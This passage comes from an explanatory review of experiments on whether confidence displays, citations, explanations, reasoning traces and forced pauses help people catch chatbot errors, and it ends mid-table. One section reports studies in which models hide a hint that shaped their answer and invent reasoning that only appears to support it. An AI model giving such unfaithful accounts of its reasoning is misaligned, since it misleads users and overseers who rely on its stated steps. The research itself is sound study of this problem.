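- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure for each.
- **Words:** red shading that was darker where the model had given a word a lower probability.

| Display | Wrong AI answers accepted (over-reliance) | Right AI answers rejected (under-reliance) | Final accuracy |
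|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% |
| Words | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and none clearly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73% of cases instead of 67%. They accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. People may have agreed more because most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so most of the text stays unshaded and looks reliable even when the answer is wrong.

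The diagram of reasoning steps had a different effect. People who saw it opened the AI's links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display. They searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34%. Yet they did not agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram in place of outside checking. That would be risky because the figures in the diagram came from the same model as the answer.

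The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the three displays also looked different and drew on different measures. The shading used word probabilities, while the other two used figures the model generated for its own confidence. The researchers argue that these differences reflect how such displays work in practice. They also did not select answers for which the model's uncertainty was a good guide to its mistakes, so better figures might have produced better decisions.

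### Highlighting doubtful text or hiding it

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested what happens when the signal is almost perfect. They asked 148 employees of their company to imagine they were journalists while reading four biographies written by ChatGPT. A typical biography contained 34 claims, 43% of them false. For earlier research, people had already judged whether each claim was true, so the experiment did not depend on a program's estimate.

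Each person saw the biographies in one of five forms. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about its subject was true, and they could check the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Form of the biography | Judgments that were right | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 58% |
| False text highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% |
| True text highlighted in blue | 78% | 60% |
| False text removed and replaced by "[..]" | 86% | 59% |
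| False text made vague | 90% | 56% |

People made better judgments when the false text was removed or made vague than when it was highlighted. The other differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that highlighting false text is worse than doing nothing, but even accurate highlights did not help. People over-relied on the AI clearly less when false text was made vague than when it was highlighted. Under-reliance did not differ clearly between the groups.

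People may have mistaken the highlights for marks of importance, since that is why readers usually highlight text. They may also have relied on the colours instead of checking Wikipedia, although the difference in checking could be due to chance. Do and Geyer cite a study of code suggestions in which participants wondered why an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out.

Hiding text would be less reliable in a real chatbot. If a program caught 80% of the false facts in a typical biography and wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones, it would leave about three false facts and remove about two true ones. The share of false facts would fall from 43% to about 15%, but readers couldn't tell which ones remained. Vagueness also works better for some facts than others. A reader may not mind learning that someone moved abroad "in the 1950s", but a doctor needs to know the exact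 dose of a drug.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which design works. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of displaying estimates of factual accuracy. People preferred and trusted a version that coloured every phrase, and they said it made the answer easier to check. These ratings don't show whether people caught more errors.

In an earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six designs for showing factuality scores raised trust. People who first doubted the answer came to trust it more, while those who first believed it came to trust it less. The scores may have corrected both groups, or the shift may be a statistical effect, because people who give an unusually high or low rating the first time tend to give a more average one the second time.

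### Helping people choose what to check

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that gives readers more than a mark. Eighteen regular LLM users aged 18 to 26 each reviewed two long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open-weight model. They had to prepare the answers for a teammate but could make only five checks on each.

For one answer, participants saw a label on every sentence showing low, medium or high support. For the other, they used U-Lens, which lists doubtful points in order of priority. It explains why each point is doubtful and suggests a way to check it, such as a web search.

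| Result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text with no error (out of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgments about the checked points | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The differences in wasted checks and time were statistically significant, but the difference in correct judgments was not. U-Lens and the sentence labels used the same statistical model to estimate whether a claim had support. U-Lens also scored smaller pieces of text and looked for tensions between them, so its advantage may come partly from having more information.

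The experiment did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. It counted wasted checks but not the errors people left in the text. That omission matters because marking some passages can make the others look safe. One participant said of an unmarked sentence that contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six of the 18 participants worried that concentrating on the marked points weakened their understanding of the whole answer.

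### When a signal can help

A reliability signal can improve someone's judgment only if it carries information that the person lacks. Testing the signal alone can't show whether it does. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and a reader can spot 12 of the mistakes unaided. One signal flags 15 mistakes, including all 12 that the reader would spot, so it adds three. Another flags only ten, but these include the eight that the reader would miss. If both signals give equally few false alarms, the second is more useful to this reader, although the first detects more mistakes.

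The experiments by Warren and colleagues and Kim and colleagues show how strongly people react to a confidence signal, but they could not show how much a good signal would help. The confidence levels and hedges in these experiments were unrelated to whether an answer was right, so nobody could have used them to find the wrong answers.

Confidence signals from real systems are often only slightly informative. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the facts that support its answer. Because these highlights might make wrong answers more convincing, the researchers had a second model rate its confidence in each one. It gave low confidence to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right answers. That difference could help a reader decide where to look first, but the second model still gave high confidence to 73% of the highlights in wrong answers.

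Showing the AI's confidence as a number has helped people in some older experiments. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people were better at judging the sentiment of texts and answering questions when they saw this number. The AI in such studies usually chose from a few fixed options, so one number could cover the whole answer.

An informative signal is of limited use if people misunderstand it, as may have happened with the orange highlights, or can't act on it. Villavicencio and colleagues used medical questions so hard that people could doubt an answer, look it up and still not find the right one. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and being very confident in the final answers, but got only half right.

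## Do sources help people catch errors?

A citation lets readers check a claim against a page written by someone else, but it also makes the answer look well founded whether or not anyone opens that page. Only checking helps people catch errors, because a wrong answer with a citation looks as well founded as a right one. People surveyed by Warren and colleagues reported looking at chatbots' sources, but browsing records and experiments suggest that few people open them.

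### Citations can raise trust without being checked

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked ChatGPT-4 ten questions of their own. The researchers cut the answers to three sentences and added zero, one or five citations. To find the citations, a program searched Google for each answer's text and took the top results. For some participants, it replaced these with results from other people's questions. Citations appeared as numbers, and people saw a citation's web address only if they moved the mouse over its number.

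Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. In an analysis that adjusted for age, education and similar factors, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the increase was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Random citations therefore still raised trust by about 0.13 points, roughly a third as much, though this figure is uncertain because the two estimates behind it each have a standard error of about 0.09.

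The penalty for random citations is hard to explain, because people couldn't tell that a citation was random without moving the mouse over it, and they did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Part of the penalty may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

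People reported less trust in the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that sceptical people check more, though seeing a poor source could also have lowered trust. Nobody graded the answers, so the experiment can't show whether citations made people accept more errors.

### How often people open the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

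The true click rate for cited sources may be somewhat higher than 1%, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary. They also collected the search pages in April, when some summaries may have cited different sources from the ones people saw. The comparison with ordinary searches doesn't prove that the summaries reduced clicking, but Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

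People seldom open sources even when their task is to judge whether an answer is accurate. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave this task to 12 students using nine chatbots. ChatGPT's sources got the most attention, but students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. In the diary study *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), ChatGPT users described checking the accuracy of information only seven times in 98 entries.

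Click rates don't count people who check an answer in other ways. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) found that users of Microsoft's Copilot often used a search engine instead. Many people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues also looked answers up on ordinary websites.

Some answers have no sources to open. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions, and 327 of the overviews cited nothing. Answers to longer, more complex and riskier questions were less likely to have citations, although readers often have the most reason to check those answers.

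### How often the source supports the claim

A cited page can be on the right topic and still not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on writing research reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic. But the page supported the claim only 39% of the time for the worst of these models, GPT-5 Mini, and 77% of the time for the best, Claude Opus 4.5.

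Longer searches made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when combining too many passages. Newer models have since replaced both.

Google's AI Overviews did better in the audit by Xu and colleagues, which covered 98,020 claims from March and April 2026. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. For 4.1%, a page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed with each other, and for 7.0%, the researchers found nothing about the claim on the pages they checked. Some of those claims may have had support on YouTube, Facebook or other social media sites, which the overviews often cited but the audit left out.

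In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and tested models from the same companies. The citation directly after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. Some of the other claims were supported by a different citation in the answer, or by a page that the chatbot found but didn't cite. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any of these pages.

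These figures differ partly because the auditors counted differently. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, while the 30–46% figure is based on only the nearest citation. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a page cited for one sentence could be marked as failing to support three others. They also counted uncertain cases as unsupported.

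*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on biomedical research questions and examined 4,649 citations to real papers and other records. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Citation accuracy is therefore 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts.

Someone checking a single claim is likely to open the nearest citation, so that citation matters most. If the support is in a different source, they may reject a true claim or give up.

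Readers can't reliably judge from a citation's appearance whether it supports a claim. Invented links are now rare, at 1–2% in the study by Amani and colleagues, so a working link is weak evidence that the claim is right. A reputable source is not much better evidence, since Xu and colleagues found that source quality was largely unrelated to whether the sources supported the claims. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no clear relationship between how often chatbots cited sources and how accurate they were. GPT-5, for example, ranked second of six for citing sources but fifth for accuracy. However, six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship.

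### Can a chatbot's personality make people click?

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, tested whether a chatbot's personality affects how often people open its sources. They hoped more clicking would improve decisions, because people who clicked on links in a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues had made better decisions.

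In a July 2025 study, 57 people read a scripted chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. The chatbot was either friendly, with emojis and jokes, or scientific, with statistics and technical terms. One of its three answers contained an error, and each answer linked to two pages with accurate information. People then answered true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each one they got right.

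Even so, 38 of the 57 people opened no links. The chatbot's personality alone had no clear effect on how many different links people opened, how often they agreed with the chatbot, how many questions they got right or how much they trusted it. Counting repeat visits, however, people loaded the source pages more often with the friendly version, so Degachi and colleagues consider personality a promising way to encourage checking.

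The evidence for this is weak. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, which raised the average to 3.6 although the median was zero. The researchers used Poisson regression, a statistical model that assumes counts vary much less than this, so it can make a difference look more certain than it is. People with low health literacy showed the opposite pattern, clicking more with the scientific version, but there were only 17 of them.

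A warm tone could also do harm. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm.

Some participants in the Delft experiment found the links reassuring without using them. One was satisfied with the chatbot "since it also pasted source links, however, I did not double check it". Another expected a chatbot to provide everything in one place and would have used Google to visit other pages.

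### What it takes to check one claim

People may check answers more often if checking takes less effort. An interface can provide a link, quote the relevant passage, or split the answer into claims and show the evidence for each. One AI Overview in the audit by Xu and colleagues described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. According to a page the Overview cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon but would not "even go into lunar orbit". The table shows how a reader could catch this error in each format.

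| Format | What the reader does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Opens the page, finds the passage about the route and compares it with the claim | The reader opens the wrong source or misses the passage |
| Quoted passage | Reads the quotation beside the answer and compares it with the claim | The quotation leaves out the important sentence |
| Claim-by-claim evidence | Sees that "crewed" has support and "orbits the Moon" does not, then reads the quotation | The program labels the claim wrongly and the reader doesn't notice |

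When sources are given as links, finding the relevant passage can take most of the effort of checking a claim. The typical AI Overview in the audit cited eight sources, and searching a page for "orbits the Moon" would miss a passage that says "lunar orbit". *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) warned the people checking AI research reports for its study about similar problems, telling them to look for citations in earlier sentences and at the end of the report, and to search the sources for paraphrases as well as exact words.

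A quoted passage saves the reader this search, but the reader depends on the program to choose the right passage. If the program quoted only the words about looping around the Moon, the false claim would look right. Claim-by-claim evidence also saves the reader from working out which part of a sentence to check, but the program may mislabel a claim.

The overviews in the audit contained about 13 claims on average. If checking a claim takes one minute with a link and ten seconds with a quotation, checking all 13 would take 13 minutes with links and about two minutes with quotations. About one claim in nine lacked support, so a reader would spend roughly nine minutes with links, or a minute and a half with quotations, to find each unsupported claim. Nine minutes may be worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a film's release date, so not opening a source isn't always careless.

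### PaperTrail: evidence for every claim

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) compared an interface that showed quoted passages with one that showed claim-by-claim evidence. Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers each edited two texts of about 300 words drafted by Google's Gemini. One text compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Participants could question a chatbot, also based on Gemini, about the papers. They used a different interface for each text, and the researchers varied which interface came first.

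In the simpler interface, clicking a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer brought up the source passage. PaperTrail instead split both the answer and the papers into claims and matched them. It showed which of the answer's claims had a match in the papers, along with the evidence, and listed relevant claims from the papers that the answer had left out. A link or quotation beside an existing sentence can't show these omissions.

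The researchers measured reliance by how little people changed the draft:

Reliance = 1 − d / n

Here d is the number of words a person added, deleted or replaced, and n is the number of words in the draft or the final text, whichever is longer. Both counts exclude common words such as "the". A score of 1 means the person changed nothing.

| Average score | Quoted passages | PaperTrail | Statistically significant difference |
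|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the LLM, but they did not edit the draft more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Learning a complicated interface may have left people with too little time and attention for editing. They had about 20 minutes per text, and new answers took about 90 seconds to appear. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".
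- People may have become more sceptical of the LLM but trusted the system as a whole because it showed its evidence.
- PaperTrail may have raised some people's trust and lowered others', so that opposite changes in their editing cancelled out.

The researchers also note that people tend to rely on quick judgments when checking is hard, and that participants never learned whether their edits had made the text more accurate.

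Another possible explanation is the study's design. PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers, but the researchers measured changes to the draft, where neither interface marked anything. So a participant could learn that the chatbot made mistakes without finding out which sentences in the draft were wrong.

The sample was also small enough that the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance. Only 26 of the 38 participants remained after the researchers excluded the others for reasons such as rushing through the tasks without using the tools or being held up by slow responses.

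Even with more people, the amount of editing would be a poor measure of whether they caught errors. Someone who corrects the only wrong number in a draft of 150 counted words scores 0.99. Someone who checks every claim and finds no errors scores 1, and so does someone who never reads the draft. Researchers could distinguish these people by planting errors in the draft, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest.

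## Do explanations and visible reasoning help?

Most chatbots give reasons with their answers, and some also show steps they wrote before answering. Seeing this reasoning could help readers reject answers that are badly reasoned. But an LLM can argue fluently for either side of a question, so its reasons may persuade readers even when the reasons are bad.

### Reasons make people accept more answers, right or wrong

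This worry predates chatbots. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is the study published in 2021 that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission questions. Bansal and Wu's team picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For most of the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. For the law questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

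On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. This was better than either people or the AI did alone, which is called synergy. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, and explanations made no clear difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, people with an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

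The book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people, who learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people stopped trusting the AI after seeing it fail on easy reviews.

### ChatGPT's explanations, contradictions and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations from an LLM. In June 2024, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong on 13 of the 48 tasks, and people gave its wrong answer as their final answer on nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they accepted a right answer (5.97).

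The participants then repeated the tasks and asked follow-up questions, such as why the answer might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Participants who avoided ChatGPT's mistakes had usually checked a source. One task was to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant believed the answer until they looked at the sources. Another noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, and worked out the right answer by asking about each fact separately.

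In August 2024 the researchers tested these features in a preregistered experiment, one whose plan they had published beforehand. Each of 308 American adults answered eight two-option factual questions and saw a prepared reply to each from an invented AI called Theta. GPT-4o had written explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to every question. The researchers varied whether the reply was right, whether it included the explanation and whether it had three links to relevant web pages. In the table, overall accuracy is the average over right and wrong replies, which were equally common.

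| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When answers came with neither, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

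Half of Theta's answers were wrong, which makes explanations look less useful than they would be with a better AI. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right nine times out of ten, they would score about 63% with answers alone and 72% with explanations. Almost all of that gain would come from people following the AI more often.

Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, people wanted to ask one 65% of the time. With an explanation, the figure fell to 28%, and it was the same for right answers.

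Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of these contradictory replies, compared with 83.3% of the wrong replies whose explanations were consistent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions involved.

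Opening the sources helped, but only modestly. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and didn't click. The linked pages were generally accurate, but most people who opened one when Theta was wrong still answered incorrectly.

A conversation can persuade people more than a bare answer does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an LLM for up to five minutes each. These conversations changed people's answers much more often than a one-line statement of which option was correct. When people never learned the right answers, an assistant that had always argued for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had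 always argued for right answers 38%. When people saw the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% for the assistant that had argued for wrong answers and 67% for the other. People learned which assistant to trust from seeing the right answers, and apparently not from the quality of the arguments.

### Explanations help when they make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. They classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed people to check the answer, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed this benefit. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified them.

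Their examples show why the same kind of explanation can work in one task and fail in another. Suppose an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. Reading that sentence is enough to check the answer. Now suppose the AI says a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find that out, which is the work the AI was supposed to save them.

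Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people rely on it. In their experiments, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

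The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The smaller mazes were easy to solve without help, so the path saved people little effort. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right…") did no better than giving no explanation, because the directions were hard work to follow. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But a program that can detect where a path breaks the rules could also reject the answer on its own.

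People also checked more when a right answer was worth more. Over-reliance was lower when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. A simplified version of the argument says that checking an answer is worthwhile if

(1 − a) × B > C

Here a is the AI's accuracy, B is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and C is the effort of checking. The formula assumes that a check always reveals the right answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. At 98% accuracy, checking is worth only one cent. As chatbots become more accurate, people have less reason to check any single answer, unless checking becomes easier too.

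### A maze, a shorter path and a drug dose

An AI might be asked to find the only reachable exit of four in a maze of 50 by 50 squares. It recommends exit B and highlights a path of 200 squares. Solving the maze alone could mean exploring much of its 2,500 squares, but a reader who traces the path and finds that no wall blocks it knows that B is right. If the path crosses a wall, the reader knows only that the explanation is wrong. Exit B could still be reachable by another route, so the reader has to search the maze anyway.

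Now suppose three exits are reachable and the question is which is nearest. The AI recommends exit A and shows a path of 200 squares. The reader can confirm that the path works but can't tell from it how far away B and C are. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help people beat the AI, but that showing the shortest path to every exit would.

A single chatbot answer can contain both kinds of claim. In the antibiotic example, anyone with a calculator could catch Claude's conversion error, since 320 mg ÷ 10 kg ÷ 24 hours is about 1.3, not 13. The reader would need a drug reference or a pharmacist to find out that the daily dose was also too low.

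Errors were also easier to spot in the maze experiments than in a chatbot's answers, because every wrong answer in the experiments came with a visible fault. An LLM can give a wrong answer with steps that look fine to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

### Can people find mistakes in a model's reasoning?

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. These steps can improve the answers, and some interfaces show them to users.

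People can often find mistakes in short pieces of reasoning when someone asks them to look. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 125 people checked solutions to school mathematics problems. They detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary text and 85.6% in a diagram that linked each number to the calculation it came from. They also took 58 seconds per problem with the diagram, compared with 65 for text. This supports the argument about the effort of checking. But 90% of the solutions in the study's collection contained an error, so the result may not hold where most answers are right and false alarms matter more.

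Rearranging the reasoning doesn't always help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to judge reasoning that GPT-5 (2025) had written in six formats. Some of the reasoning contained a planted error. With plain step-by-step text, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct versions. With the most popular format, which began with a plan, they found only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms 19.2% of the time. GPT-5 wrote new reasoning for each format, whereas the diagrams in the mathematics experiment kept the same steps and made them easier to follow. The figures are rough because each person judged only one example of each format. All six examples also dealt with the same problem, so people could compare a faulty version with a correct one.

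Missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one piece of AI reasoning about whether someone's behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. The table shows how often they said the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
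| Important step left out | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Omissions were also the most common fault the researchers found in the unedited reasoning of six models, just as they were the most common severe errors in the medical tests described earlier. People who read Park and colleagues' examples noticed fewer errors when the text sounded confident, but they did not report trusting the system more. Their trust was closely tied to whether they agreed with the AI's verdict. This is understandable on moral questions, because people have their own views and nobody can look up the answer.

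### Full reasoning, summaries and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked secondary school graduates to judge answers by DeepSeek R1 (2025) to eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow the reasoning but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Half the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different display.

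| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The conclusion better fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both. Arguments on both sides were the only display that noticeably raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to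 46.9% amounts to about seven judgments and could be due to chance.

Two-sided explanations had mixed results in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues too. When the AI was unsure, showing the case for the other answer made people agree with the AI less often, but their final accuracy did not clearly improve. They may have become suspicious without being able to work out the right answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) showed that an LLM's reasons for or against an answer changed how plausible people found it, even when the question needed only common sense.

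Palod and colleagues also asked whether each display helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full reasoning traces. But a different model had written the arguments after seeing the answer, so they could not have been a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached it. People may therefore feel they understand an AI because of an explanation that is unrelated to how it works.

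### Do the steps show how the model reached its answer?

Researchers call a model's reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. They can test this by putting a hint in the question, such as a suggestion that the answer is C, and checking whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models often gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of such research, models often invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer. They also sometimes correct a mistake without changing the written steps, so a reader may find an error that had no effect on the answer.

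Another test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the model gives the same answer after such changes, the reasoning probably did little to produce it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 study in which models kept writing long after their answer was settled.

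A model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, according to two 2025 studies that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites. A model depends on its written steps more when working through a long calculation than when recalling a capital city. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) tested four open-weight models in eight languages and found that they depended more on their written reasoning in languages with less training text. In languages with more training text, such as English, they tended to keep the answer they recalled.

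Users often can't see a model's original reasoning steps. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary instead. A summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out the step that contained the mistake.

### Reading the steps as proof

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers who use reasoning traces as evidence should first test whether the traces represent the model's decision process. A chatbot user can't run such tests, but can check whether the steps are correct. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, whether the steps are correct matters more than whether they show how the model reached its answer. A valid path through a maze proves that the exit is right, and a valid Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, even if the AI guessed the answer first and worked out the steps afterwards.

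Most chatbot reasoning falls well short of such a proof. A reader can redo a calculation, look up a stated fact and ask whether the conclusion follows, but even if every step passes these checks, the answer can still be wrong because something is missing. Steps the reader can't check add little evidence that the answer is right, even if they sound sensible.

Faithfulness matters when someone treats the reasoning as a second opinion. If a doctor suggests a dose and the chatbot replies with reasoning that ends at the same number, the chatbot may have started from the doctor's number and found reasons for it without saying so. The reasoning would then look like independent support when it isn't. The doctor would learn more by asking for the dose without suggesting one.

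## When should an interface make people stop and think?

People often have the means to catch an AI's mistake, such as a calculator or a link, but don't use them. An interface can slow people down by making them answer first, wait for the AI's advice, or click a button to request it. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where wrong diagnoses often result from biased or hasty reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. Hospitals have tried checklists, "time-outs" before a diagnosis, and asking doctors to explicitly rule out an alternative.

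Interfaces that make people stop and think are based on the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and habitual, the other slow and deliberate. Explanations can expose an AI's mistake only if people read them slowly. But many people seem to form a general view of whether an AI is any good, and then follow or ignore its answers out of habit.

### Answering first, waiting or asking for the advice

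In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements with estimates of carbohydrate and flavour.

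In the simple designs, the advice and explanation appeared at once, in one version with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs:

- people answered before seeing the advice, as in a two-step task
- people waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image
- people saw the advice only if they clicked a button

| Result | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
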